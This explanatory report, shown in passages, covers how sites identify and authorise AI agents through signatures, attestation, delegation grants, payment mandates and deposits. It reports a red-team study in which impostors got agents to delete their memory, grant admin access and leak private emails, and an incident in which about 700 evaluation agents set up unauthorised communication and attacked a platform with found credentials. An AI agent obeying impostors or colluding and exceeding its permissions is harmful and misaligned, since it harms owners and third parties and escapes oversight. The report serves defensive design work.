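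Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reported in November 2026 that Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had passed 800 entries and was receiving about 50 applications a week. The count can include agents that don't sign their requests, since Cloudflare also recognises bots in other ways. Most web requests still have no signature, so a site that refused unsigned agents would probably lose many honest ones.

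Some engineers doubted the whole approach. At the Montréal meeting in November 2025, three participants asked the group to define the problem and use cases first, according to the IETF minutes. One of them, Brian Campbell, thought it would take fewer resources to have the agent present a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. Meunier and Major chose to sign the request itself so that the signature stays attached when the request passes through other companies' servers.

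### The gatekeeper objection

Many sites will never check a signature themselves, because a company such as Cloudflare does it for them. Critics fear that a few such companies will decide which agents can use the web. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) puts Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at more than 16%.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signatures solve a real problem but objects that Cloudflare's implementation makes the company both the judge of which agents are trustworthy and their gateway to websites. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, worries similarly about Cloudflare keeping an index of agents it has approved. Bright Data, in *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many*, accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a "toll booth" for public information. Bright Data sells web scraping services, so it stands to lose business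 if more sites block bots that Cloudflare hasn't approved.

Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* argues that when AI crawlers are blocked, large companies can pay for access while researchers and start-ups lose it. Small agent developers could face the same problem if sites admit only agents on one company's list.

Cloudflare has replied that anyone should be able to publish a list of agents, and that it wants sites to choose which of many competing curators to trust. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a format for these lists, or registries. Each registry is a text file of web addresses, and each address leads to a card where an agent's operator gives details such as its name, contact address, purpose and expected number of requests. A consumer group could put such a file on any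 public server, and a site could use it instead of Cloudflare's. A site can also do without a registry, since the request itself includes the address of the keys.

This is a good answer to the claim that the standard itself creates a gatekeeper. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the power a provider gains by handling so much traffic, because many site owners keep the default settings. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September 2026, new domains would by default block traffic that Cloudflare classes as agents from pages with advertisements, but still admit search crawlers. Customers can change the setting, even on the free plan. A shop that wants its customers' agents to visit should check its provider's default.

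### Testing which model is running

A signature does not identify the software the company runs behind its address. The company could replace the agent's model or rewrite its instructions and keep signing with the same key. The cards proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues have no field for the model either.

Suppose a marketplace admits an agent because its model did well in tests for deception. The operator could then save money by switching to a smaller model that nobody has tested. Asking the agent which model it runs on doesn't help much, because the operator can tell it what to answer.

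A better method is to compare the agent's answers with those of a reference, a copy of the model that the tester knows to be genuine. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester has to ask both many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

For example, a tester might ask for a random number from 1 to 10. Suppose the reference model picks 7 in 120 of 200 attempts, and the agent picks it in 90 of 200. If both were the same model, a gap at least this large would appear only about three times in a thousand, so the tester has good evidence that something differs. If each made only 20 attempts and picked 7 in the same proportions (12 and 9 times), the gap would be very weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time.

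A test of this kind can use whole texts and many different prompts. The tester calculates how different the two sets of answers are, then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the difference again. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester knows how large a difference chance alone produces. If the original difference exceeds 99% of the random ones, the two sets probably didn't come from the same source.

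An agent's answers can differ from the reference even when the operator hasn't switched models. The agent's standing instructions, tools and memory of earlier conversations all affect its answers. A genuine model can also answer differently because the operator has changed how much randomness it uses or compressed it to save memory. To test the model alone, the tester needs the operator to allow prompts to be sent directly to it, under the same settings as the reference.

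Such access also lets a dishonest operator cheat. The operator could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or it could use the substitute for only one request in ten. In the example above, the second method would reduce the expected gap from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and the tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Tests are harder to evade if they look like ordinary customers' requests and arrive at unpredictable times.

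Even when an agent passes the test honestly, a tester who sends prompts directly to the model learns nothing about the instructions the operator gives it for dealing with customers. Depending on those instructions, the same model might mention a used car's flood damage or leave it out.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware can provide more direct evidence of which software is running. Some processors can run a program in a protected part of memory that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. When the program starts, the processor calculates a digest of it, called a hash. The checker sends a one-time number, and the processor signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer has certified. This produces a signed statement called an attestation. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

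For an AI agent, the hash has to cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the program that runs them. Large models usually run on graphics processors, so those need to be protected and attested too.

The attestation also has to be linked to the agent's requests. Otherwise, an operator could show the hotel an attestation from one machine and send requests from another. One solution is to generate the agent's Web Bot Auth key inside the protected memory and include the public key in the attestation. As long as the private key never leaves that memory, a valid signature shows that the request came from the attested program.

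Attestation detects even a tiny change to the weights, and the operator can't evade it by recognising test questions. But the checker needs to know the correct hash. Anyone can calculate it if the developer has published the weights. Otherwise, the checker has to rely on the developer or an auditor to say which hash belongs to which model.

A correct hash also doesn't mean the model is honest. The agents in the AISI case were running the models AISI had selected for the exercise, so an attestation would have been accurate but wouldn't have warned the maintainer about the malicious code.

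Changes to the agent's instructions are harder to cover than changes to the model. The operator can include its standing instructions in the hash, so that a hotel would notice if they changed. But a customer's own instructions arrive after the program has started, so the attestation remains valid even if the customer tells the agent to claim that a rival hotel has offered half the price. The protected program could sign a record of everything the customer asked for, but showing that to the hotel might reveal the most the customer is willing to pay.

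Neither attestation nor a statistical test detects when a model has false data, such as an outdated hotel listing. Prompt injection can also mislead an attested agent, because the hidden commands don't change the program that attestation checks.

Finally, attestation requires trust in the hardware. The operator often controls the machine, and anyone who extracted a processor's key could sign false attestations. A customer who runs an agent on an old laptop may not have a suitable processor. A platform could reasonably ask for attestation from a company whose agents move large sums, but a general requirement would exclude many honest users.

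### Scripts and people posing as agents

Some services now welcome agents and offer pages or programming interfaces for them. An ordinary script can use these to submit junk thousands of times with almost no effort, and people or agents then have to spend time or computing power reading it. A signature doesn't solve this, because a script can sign requests as easily as an agent can.

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose that a service ask for evidence that a language model is taking part. They count a model as taking part when its output helps to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. They tested a challenge that works like a CAPTCHA for language models.

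The service starts with a private library of report templates and questions. For each challenge, it fills a template with randomly chosen names and values and also stores them as data, so it can calculate the answer from the data while the visitor has to find it in the text. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report describes six substances, and the visitor has to work out which of two receptors has the higher value on a particular measure. The two values, 0.14 and 8.35, are in the same paragraph, but the report contains dozens of other numbers, and an early passage gives the misleading impression that the receptors behave alike.

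Xu and Li gave 100 of these challenges to eight language models and two simple scripts. The models answered 96.5% correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. The scripts scored 21% and 4%. A challenge used 1,647 tokens on average, which are the pieces of text that models process and operators usually pay for. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The server took about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer.

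The better script's 21% success rate is high enough to matter if visitors can try again. If its attempts were independent, it would pass at least once in five tries about 69% of the time. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance of passing to about 1%, but the weakest model would then pass only about 61% of the time. Honest agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, safety filters stopped Claude Haiku 5.5 from answering two questions on food safety.

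A determined attacker could probably write a better script than the two in the experiment, which used general rules such as looking for words from the question and choosing the nearest plausible answer. The library had only 40 templates, so someone who collected enough challenges could work out the templates and write rules for each. Xu and Li recommend keeping the library secret and replacing it regularly.

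The challenge doesn't keep people out either. Someone posing as an agent could read the report and answer the question, or paste both into a chatbot, which would count as model participation under the definition. Xu and Li did not test people on the challenges.

They also tried to recognise agents by behaviour alone. Twelve people, six kinds of script and three agents made 720 visits to a test shop, and four classifiers sorted the visits that had usable browser data into people, scripts and agents. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks they had not seen in training. None of them mislabelled a person, but the test included only 24 human visits, by four people. They made errors only in telling scripts from agents, which is the distinction that matters here. Two of the classifiers labelled about 13% of script visits as agents. Some of the scripts were designed to pose as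 agents by using the same browser tools, and scripts and agents that shared a tool had identical network fingerprints.

Xu and Li suggest combining the evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor gets 100 for either passing a challenge or presenting a verified declaration that it is an agent, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. Giving 100 for a declaration undermines the purpose of the score because, as Xu and Li argue, a script can use an authenticated identity. A service that needs evidence that a visitor is using a model should use signatures to recognise returning visitors and still require the challenge.

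A visitor can also use a model to pass one challenge and then let a script take over. If the script then makes 1,000 submissions, the visitor has used fewer than two tokens per submission. Xu and Li therefore suggest limiting what a pass allows and how long it lasts. If a forum required a new challenge after every ten posts, visitors would need about 165 tokens per post, including honest agents.

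## Finding who answers for an agent and what it may do

Signatures and attestations don't show whom an agent is acting for or what that person has allowed. An airline can use them to confirm that a request comes from a well-known travel assistant, but it still won't know whether any customer asked for the flight. The assistant could name a customer who has never used it, or spend $900 on behalf of one who set a limit of $400.

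Many people give an agent their own password instead of setting separate permissions for it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US government's standards institute, describes this as a common pattern that makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. For example, an airline that sees a customer's login can't tell whether she or her agent made a booking. The agent can also do everything she can, including cancelling her other bookings.

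South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. He recommends delegation instead, where the agent identifies itself as an agent and presents evidence of what the user has allowed it to do. Companies generally don't do this yet, even with their own agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite industry figures according to which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

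### A flight for up to $400

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Madrid to Oslo on 12 November and asks an assistant to buy one ticket for up to $400. The assistant leaves the search for fares to a specialised sub-agent. The traveller, the assistant and the sub-agent each have a private key, and the airline has the traveller's public key on file in her customer account. Two signed grants connect them:

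| | Traveller's grant | Assistant's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Traveller | Assistant |
| Recipient's public key | Assistant's | Sub-agent's |
| Principal | Traveller | Traveller |
| Allowed actions | Search for flights and buy one ticket | Search for flights |
| Trip | Madrid to Oslo, 12 November | Madrid to Oslo, 12 November |
| Spending limit | $400, including taxes and fees | $0 |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on 1 November | 10 a.m. on 1 November |
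| Further delegation | Searching only | None |
| Grant number | 5107 | 5107-1 |

Both grants also contain a web address where the airline can check whether anyone has withdrawn them. The booking then works as follows:

1. The sub-agent sends its search to the airline with both grants attached, and signs the request with its own key.
2. The airline checks the signature on the traveller's grant with the public key in her account.
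3. That grant contains the assistant's public key, which the airline uses to check the signature on the assistant's grant.
4. The assistant's grant contains the sub-agent's public key, which the airline uses to check the signature on the request.
5. The airline compares the two grants row by row, checks the time, and looks up whether either grant has been withdrawn. It then returns the fares.
6. The assistant chooses a fare of $362 and orders the ticket itself, attaching only the traveller's grant. The airline repeats the relevant checks and sells the ticket.

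If the sub-agent tried to buy the ticket, the airline would refuse, because the assistant's grant covers only searching. The assistant couldn't solve this by writing a broader grant, because permissions may stay the same or narrow at each step but never grow. In a chain of any length, the last agent may take only the actions that appear in every grant, spend no more than the lowest limit, and act no later than the earliest expiry. An assistant that wrote $600 into a grant would still pass on at most $400.

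A thief who copied both grants couldn't use them without one of the private keys. Many systems lack this protection because they use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in settings files and logs.

An airline can't enforce the one-ticket limit on its own. A dishonest assistant could use the same grant to buy tickets from three airlines, each of which would see a valid grant that it hadn't sold a ticket against before. Some party that sees all the purchases has to count them, and the traveller's bank is well placed to do so. The airline can also see from the grant, before quoting a fare, that the traveller would pay $400. She could avoid this by signing a separate grant for searching, with no price in it, and leaving the bank to check the price limit.

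### Expiry and withdrawal

Suppose the traveller decides at 9.30 a.m. to take the train. She withdraws grant 5107, and the service at the listed address marks it as withdrawn. An airline that checks with the service before every sale will refuse any order made under the grant from then on. An airline that downloads a list once an hour, and last did so at 9 a.m., could sell the assistant a ticket until 10 a.m.

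The airline also has to check every grant in the chain. The traveller withdrew the one she signed, and she may not know that the sub-agent exists. If the airline looked up only grant 5107-1, it would keep answering the sub-agent's searches.

How well withdrawal works depends on who writes the narrower grants. In the example, the assistant wrote one itself, which is fast because it doesn't have to contact anyone else. It could instead ask a central authorisation server for a narrower token for the sub-agent. This adds a delay at each step, but the server has a record of every token and can stop issuing them. South describes withdrawal as largely unsolved for chains of self-written grants, because a user has no clear way to reach every agent that has received one. He points to a standard for notifying other services of security events in near real time, but it only helps with services that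 use it.

South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, because notice of its withdrawal may arrive late. With a limit of one use, the traveller could lose at most one $400 ticket in that half hour, provided someone keeps count of the uses. Short expiry times also limit the damage, though an agent can take many actions in five minutes.

If the cheapest fare is $430, the assistant needs new permission. An existing standard lets it send a request to the traveller's phone and carry on with other work until she answers. This suits occasional exceptions. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to press "allow" without reading them, so approvals may mean very little if a site asks for them at every step.

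The traveller herself also has to give the approval. If the assistant can operate the device that holds her login key, it might be able to approve its own request. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov raised this problem at an industry conference in 2026 and proposed checking for a live face. iProov sells face verification, so it has an interest in that solution, but the problem applies to any approval that software can give.

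### When an agent obeys an impostor

An agent can also mislead an airline about its principal because somebody has misled the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

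In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID number didn't match the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. At the researcher's instruction, it deleted the files containing its memory and settings and gave the researcher administrative access.

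Another researcher later used the same trick to make an agent warn its email contacts about a dangerous person who did not exist. Within minutes, several recipients were asking about the message. It came from the agent's own account, so checking the sender would not have helped them.

Some researchers succeeded without posing as the owner. The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers, even when the requests did nothing for the owner. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. The agents seemed to give more weight to whether a request looked suspicious than to whether the person was entitled to make it. One refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it.

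Other attempts failed. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and to have lost his Discord account to a thief. Neither agent believed him. But they checked by asking the Discord account whether it still belonged to their owner, and a thief would also have said yes. An owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, not how often they do. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the researchers didn't record every failed attempt. The software was at an early stage, and newer models may do better. The study is still good evidence that an agent's belief about who is instructing it gives a counterparty little reason to trust the agent.

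A signed grant would have prevented the worst outcome in the first test if the agent's software had accepted permission changes only with the owner's signature. For Discord, Shapira and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. Neither measure guarantees that every instruction comes from the owner. An impostor who fooled the traveller's assistant could still have it buy an unwanted flight, but only one, on that route and for no more than $400.

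### What the counterparty learns from each design

Several competing designs for delegation give the counterparty different information. The most established is the access token used in OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. South recommends a version with separate fields for the user and the agent. An airline that receives one can record that the assistant bought the ticket on the traveller's behalf, so an investigator can later tell the traveller's actions from the assistant's. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but they found no standard in use for checking a chain of delegations. The airline needs one as soon as the sub-agent is involved.

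Payment mandates are more specific, as each is a signed record of what the user has allowed an agent to buy. The best-known design is AP2, which Google developed. Its first version had an Intent Mandate for the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate for the particular purchase. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. According to the podcast blog No Hacks, the merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, and the companies that process the payment receive the Payment Mandate. Either mandate can be open, which sets limits for the agent to work within, or closed, which ties it to a finished purchase.

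For the Oslo flight, the traveller would sign open mandates for one ticket at up to $400, and closed mandates would record the purchase at $362. If she later denied authorising it, the airline and the bank could compare the two. The comparison would also show if the assistant had overspent, for example by paying $450. It wouldn't help her if the assistant chose a flight within her limits but with a fourteen-hour stopover, because she hadn't thought to rule that out.

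The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, calls purchases made while the user is absent a key addition in the new version. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, argues that today's payment systems are designed for a human who is present at checkout and provide little evidence of what an absent user intended. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that the alliance announced two working groups on 28 April 2026, one on how agents authenticate and one on payments. Google has donated AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard has contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent.

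Mandates are optional for now. In UCP, a protocol for shopping through agents, a shop lists AP2 in a file at a fixed address on its website, and the shop and the shopping platform use mandates only if the platform supports them too (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*). A shop that accepts purchases without mandates therefore gains no protection against an agent that withholds one.

A newer protocol, x401, lets any online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the proof can cover a person's identity or a narrower fact, such as age, membership of an organisation or authority to sign for a company. If an agent tried to reserve forty rooms for a firm, the hotel could demand proof that someone with authority at the firm had approved the booking. The identity company Proof launched x401 and supplied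 the first working implementation, and most of what is known about the protocol comes from the company's own announcement.

Registries instead list agents or services in advance. Their value depends on what the registrar checks. South criticises an early method of registration in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to outside tools, because any client could register without a link to a real developer or organisation. This produced many registered but anonymous clients. The protocol's public registries help an agent find a new service, but the agent's user has no reason to trust that service and the service has no reason to trust the agent.

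| Design | What the airline learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Access token with user and agent | Who delegated, to which agent, for which actions | Whether the user wanted this ticket |
| Payment mandate | What the user allowed and what the agent bought | Whether the agent chose sensibly within the limits |
| x401 | Whichever facts about the person or organisation it asked for | Anything it didn't ask for |
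| Registry entry | What the registrar recorded about the agent | Whether anyone authorised this request |

Knowing the principal gives the airline someone to complain to, but it may not settle who pays. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, says protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Courts also have long-established law on people who act for others, such as estate agents, but it was not written for software. The American Arbitration Association has proposed a standard under which agents exchange the terms of a deal, the governing law and the procedure for disputes before they trade.

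### Copies, short lives and new abilities

When people delegate to other people, they rely on facts that don't hold for software. A human travel agent can only be in one place at a time, will still exist the next day, and rarely gains new skills overnight.

If an operator copies an assistant together with its private key, both copies produce valid signatures and the airline can't tell them apart. A thousand copies that each bought one $400 ticket would spend $400,000 on a grant meant for one ticket, which is another reason to count purchases centrally. Operators can also give each running copy its own short-lived key, similar to the instance identifiers Chan and colleagues proposed. The airline could then block a copy hijacked by planted instructions without blocking the others. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside a company's systems, can issue such keys automatically after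 checking the program that requests one. But South notes that SPIFFE relies on control of the machines involved, so an airline can't directly confirm what the assistant's operator checked.

Some agents exist for only a few seconds. By the time a customer complains, the sub-agent that gave the wrong fare may no longer exist to be blocked. Responsibility has to rest with someone who will still be there, such as the principal or the operator, and the airline needs a record linking the agent to them. An agent's permissions can also remain after it is gone. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists such orphaned identities and unused credentials among the main risks because attackers can exploit them.

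Kantara calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities grow but its permissions stay the same. For example, a traveller might let an assistant manage her bookings when it can only look up departure times. If an update then lets it negotiate refunds and change flights, her original permission covers those actions too. This is less of a problem when permissions list specific actions than when they are broad. An operator could also make permissions expire when it installs a major update, but users would then get more permission requests, which they tend to approve without reading.

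*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to its model, its observed behaviour, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human, to guard against operators who secretly replace the model. The delegation is the most useful part for a counterparty because it identifies someone to hold responsible even if the operator has evaded the checks on the model.

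### A week without an answer

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows what can happen when nobody can quickly connect agents to their operator. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work in isolation. Biometric Update, citing an investigation by the research organisation METR, reports that the agents set up an unauthorised way to communicate and that around 700 joined an attack on the platform. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with one another.

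According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents, but it didn't discover that they were probably its own until the 20th, seven days after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's group on identity risk, cites the case as an example of agents misrepresenting themselves as human, but the reported details fit stolen credentials better. A login with a stolen credential appears to come from the credential's owner, which leads investigators to the wrong party.

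An operator could attach its own identifier to all traffic leaving its test network, at a point the agents don't control. Hugging Face could then have contacted OpenAI on the first day. Identifiers attached by the agents themselves would probably not have helped, since the agents were using other people's credentials. Agents that found another route to the internet would send unlabelled traffic, but labels on even part of the traffic would have given investigators a lead.

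### Public schemes

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began work on this in February 2026 with a concept paper. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its identity to a human's. They proposed to study five areas:

- identifying agents and telling them apart from people
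- managing what agents may access
- linking agents to the users who delegate to them
- logging what agents do
- tracking where an agent's instructions and data come from

The paper dealt with agents inside companies. Marketplaces and airlines are concerned with agents from untrusted outside sources, which the paper left to possible later work.

That has partly changed. The centre received around 650 responses by email, and Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told the same 2026 conference that it would also look at consumer uses. NIST's blog post explains that these are harder because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not recognise it as one, whereas a company can decide which identities its own agents have. The post concludes that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

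The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) Galluzzo (2026) writes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the next step is a project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents. Shops will have to wait some time for a finished NIST guide to dealing with customers' agents.

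Galluzzo also reported that more respondents want to develop existing standards than want something new. Otsuka and colleagues take the second view, arguing that extending systems designed for people can't provide identity for agents. The flight example partly supports both views. Ordinary signatures and expiry dates were enough for the traveller to authorise her assistant, but counting purchases across airlines and withdrawing grants from unknown sub-agents need cooperation that today's standards don't provide.

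Two governments have more ambitious plans. Biometric Update reports that Estonia intends to assign digital identities to AI agents. China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which has seven parts and includes a single framework for managing the identities of all agents. A national scheme could give people and businesses dealing with an agent a dependable way to find who is responsible for it, at least if the agent is registered in that country. They still couldn't trace a fraudster abroad this way unless other countries recognised and enforced the same identities.

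An airline can offer delegation to its own customers without waiting for any of this. It could let the traveller log in, name her assistant and set a limit of $400 for one ticket. The airline itself would issue the grant, count the purchases and process any withdrawal of the grant, so it wouldn't depend on another company's records. South considers existing standards adequate when one organisation controls the whole system. The traveller would have to repeat the process with each airline, and the $400 limit would apply separately at each one.

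## Making deception costly through reputation and deposits

A signed grant can stop an agent from overspending but doesn't prevent a seller's agent from lying about the goods. A marketplace can discourage such lies by making them unprofitable. This only works if the seller has something to lose, such as a good reputation that brings in future sales, or a deposit that the marketplace keeps if it catches the agent deceiving a buyer.

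### When deception pays

Suppose an agent sells used laptops and can earn the seller an extra $200 by describing a worn machine as nearly new. Whether the lie pays depends on four quantities:

- G, the gain from the lie, which the seller keeps even if the marketplace finds out
- p, the chance that the marketplace finds out
- D, the deposit
- V, the future profit that the seller loses along with its good name

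An honest seller keeps the deposit and the good name. A dishonest one gains G but loses both with probability p, an average loss of p(D + V). Honesty therefore pays better if

p(D + V) > G

If G is $200, p is 0.3 and V is $100, then D + V must exceed 200 divided by 0.3, or about $667, so the deposit D must exceed about $567.

A good name deters only if it is expensive to replace. If a new identity costs $5 and buyers trust newcomers as much as anyone else, a seller who loses its name can pay $5 and carry on. V is then only $5, and the deposit must exceed about $662. Other changes to the example make a bigger difference:

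| Change to the original example | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $567 |
| A new identity costs $5 | $662 |
| The chance of detection is 60% | $233 |
| The chance of detection is 5% | $3,900 |
| The marketplace takes back the $200 when it detects the lie | $367 |
| The marketplace also wrongly punishes 1% of honest sales | $590 |
| The agent makes ten such sales at once against one deposit | $1,958 |

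The marketplace can take back the $200 if it holds the buyer's payment until the buyer has had time to check the laptop. The seller then gains only when the lie goes undetected, which is 70% of the time.

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because honest sellers lose money too. With a deposit of $590, an honest seller would lose about $7 per sale on average. In the last row, the marketplace has a 97% chance of detecting at least one of the ten lies if the chances of detecting each are independent, but it can take the deposit only once. Because an agent can make many sales at once, a marketplace should base the deposit on the total value of the agent's open sales rather than set it per account.

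### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can change their names freely. In their model, members of a large online community meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of each name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old member with a new name.

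When members can't change their names, they can cooperate almost all the time by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and be treated well again. The community could threaten to stop all cooperation after any cheating, but then a single mistake or malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

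The community can instead put newcomers at a disadvantage. Newcomers cooperate, and established members sometimes cheat them, just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where members occasionally make mistakes. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, or its owner would cheat and replace it. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established members.

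If a share α of the members leaves after each round, dues make the community lose about α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring. If α is 10%, the loss is about 5%. Honest newcomers bear this loss even though they have done nothing wrong.

Dues can take the form of delay or risk. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. An agent marketplace could similarly delay payments to new sellers. In the laptop example, if delays and lost sales cost a new seller $95 on top of the $5 for the identity, V would return to $100 and the deposit to $567.

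Many sites instead limit newcomers to small transactions. Friedman and Resnick's model implies that this is less efficient than dues, because the community loses the benefit of larger trades. But a limit reduces the most a newcomer can gain from one lie, an amount their model treats as fixed. A site that is poor at detecting deception may reasonably prefer limits.

Distrust can also drive honest people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, in which a girl who said she was 15 deceived the others for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting, and members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

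### Entry fees and deposits

A site can also charge for each identity directly. Friedman and Resnick object that a fee can exclude poor members and still fail to deter rich ones. In one of their examples, members stay for ten rounds on average, so a cooperative member earns about 10 points. A poor member values each unit of money at 1 point and a rich member values it at a hundredth of a point. Cheating once brings an extra point, so the fee has to exceed 100 units to deter rich members, and no poor member would pay that much to earn 10 points.

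A deposit is easier on honest members than an entry fee because they get it back. At 10% annual interest, tying up $567 for 30 days costs about $4.70. But some honest sellers won't have $567, and a deposit, unlike an entry fee, requires somebody with the authority to decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick considered this a disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust such authorities.

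The marketplace also has to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If buyers receive all of it, they have a reason to make false complaints. It is safer to pay buyers only for their actual loss and spend the rest on something that neither they nor the marketplace profit from.

### One party with many names

Dues and deposits make each identity more expensive, but they don't stop one party from having several. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that a system can't prevent this without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, except under conditions Douceur considered unrealistic for large systems.

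Without such an authority, a site can only ask identities to do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, it could send every agent a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve. But an operator with a thousand times the computing power can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand agents. The site also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, even someone with one laptop can register any number of agents by solving the puzzles one after another.

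Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a site accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many others as they like.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers either proposed certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution. Douceur warned that some systems depend on such an authority without making this explicit. For example, a site that treats each IP address as a separate party relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and its defence fails if addresses become easy to obtain.

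A deposit is a better test than a puzzle in that the money stays locked up while the identity is in use, so the same $567 can't support two identities at once. Someone with $56,700 can still open 100 accounts. This may be acceptable for sales, where each account has its own deposit at risk, but not for votes or reviews, where 100 accounts could decide the result. For those, a site needs an issuer it trusts, such as one that gives each person a single credential.

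### How sellers game ratings

Two agents, possibly run by the same operator, can raise each other's ratings by trading trivial items and leaving perfect reviews. Accepting reviews only from paying customers makes this more expensive, but the agents can pass the same money back and forth, losing only the marketplace's fee. With a 5% fee, 100 reviews, each for a $10 sale, would cost $50 in total.

A marketplace can limit the damage by capping how much any reviewer, or any group of accounts with the same source of funds, contributes to a score. It can also let each participant choose whom to trust. Under a draft Ethereum standard, an agent can endorse others or refuse to rely on them, and in its own decisions its refusals override anyone else's endorsements. Perfect reviews from strangers then count for little unless someone the agent trusts has endorsed those strangers. However, honest newcomers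 without connections find it harder to get started.

Ratings can also be too positive because customers fear retaliation or are paid not to complain. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when it was justified, apparently because users worried about getting negative feedback in return. One buyer received a cheque for more than he had paid, with a request not to leave a negative comment. A site can prevent retaliation by publishing both sides' reviews at the same time, but it can't easily detect private payments for silence.

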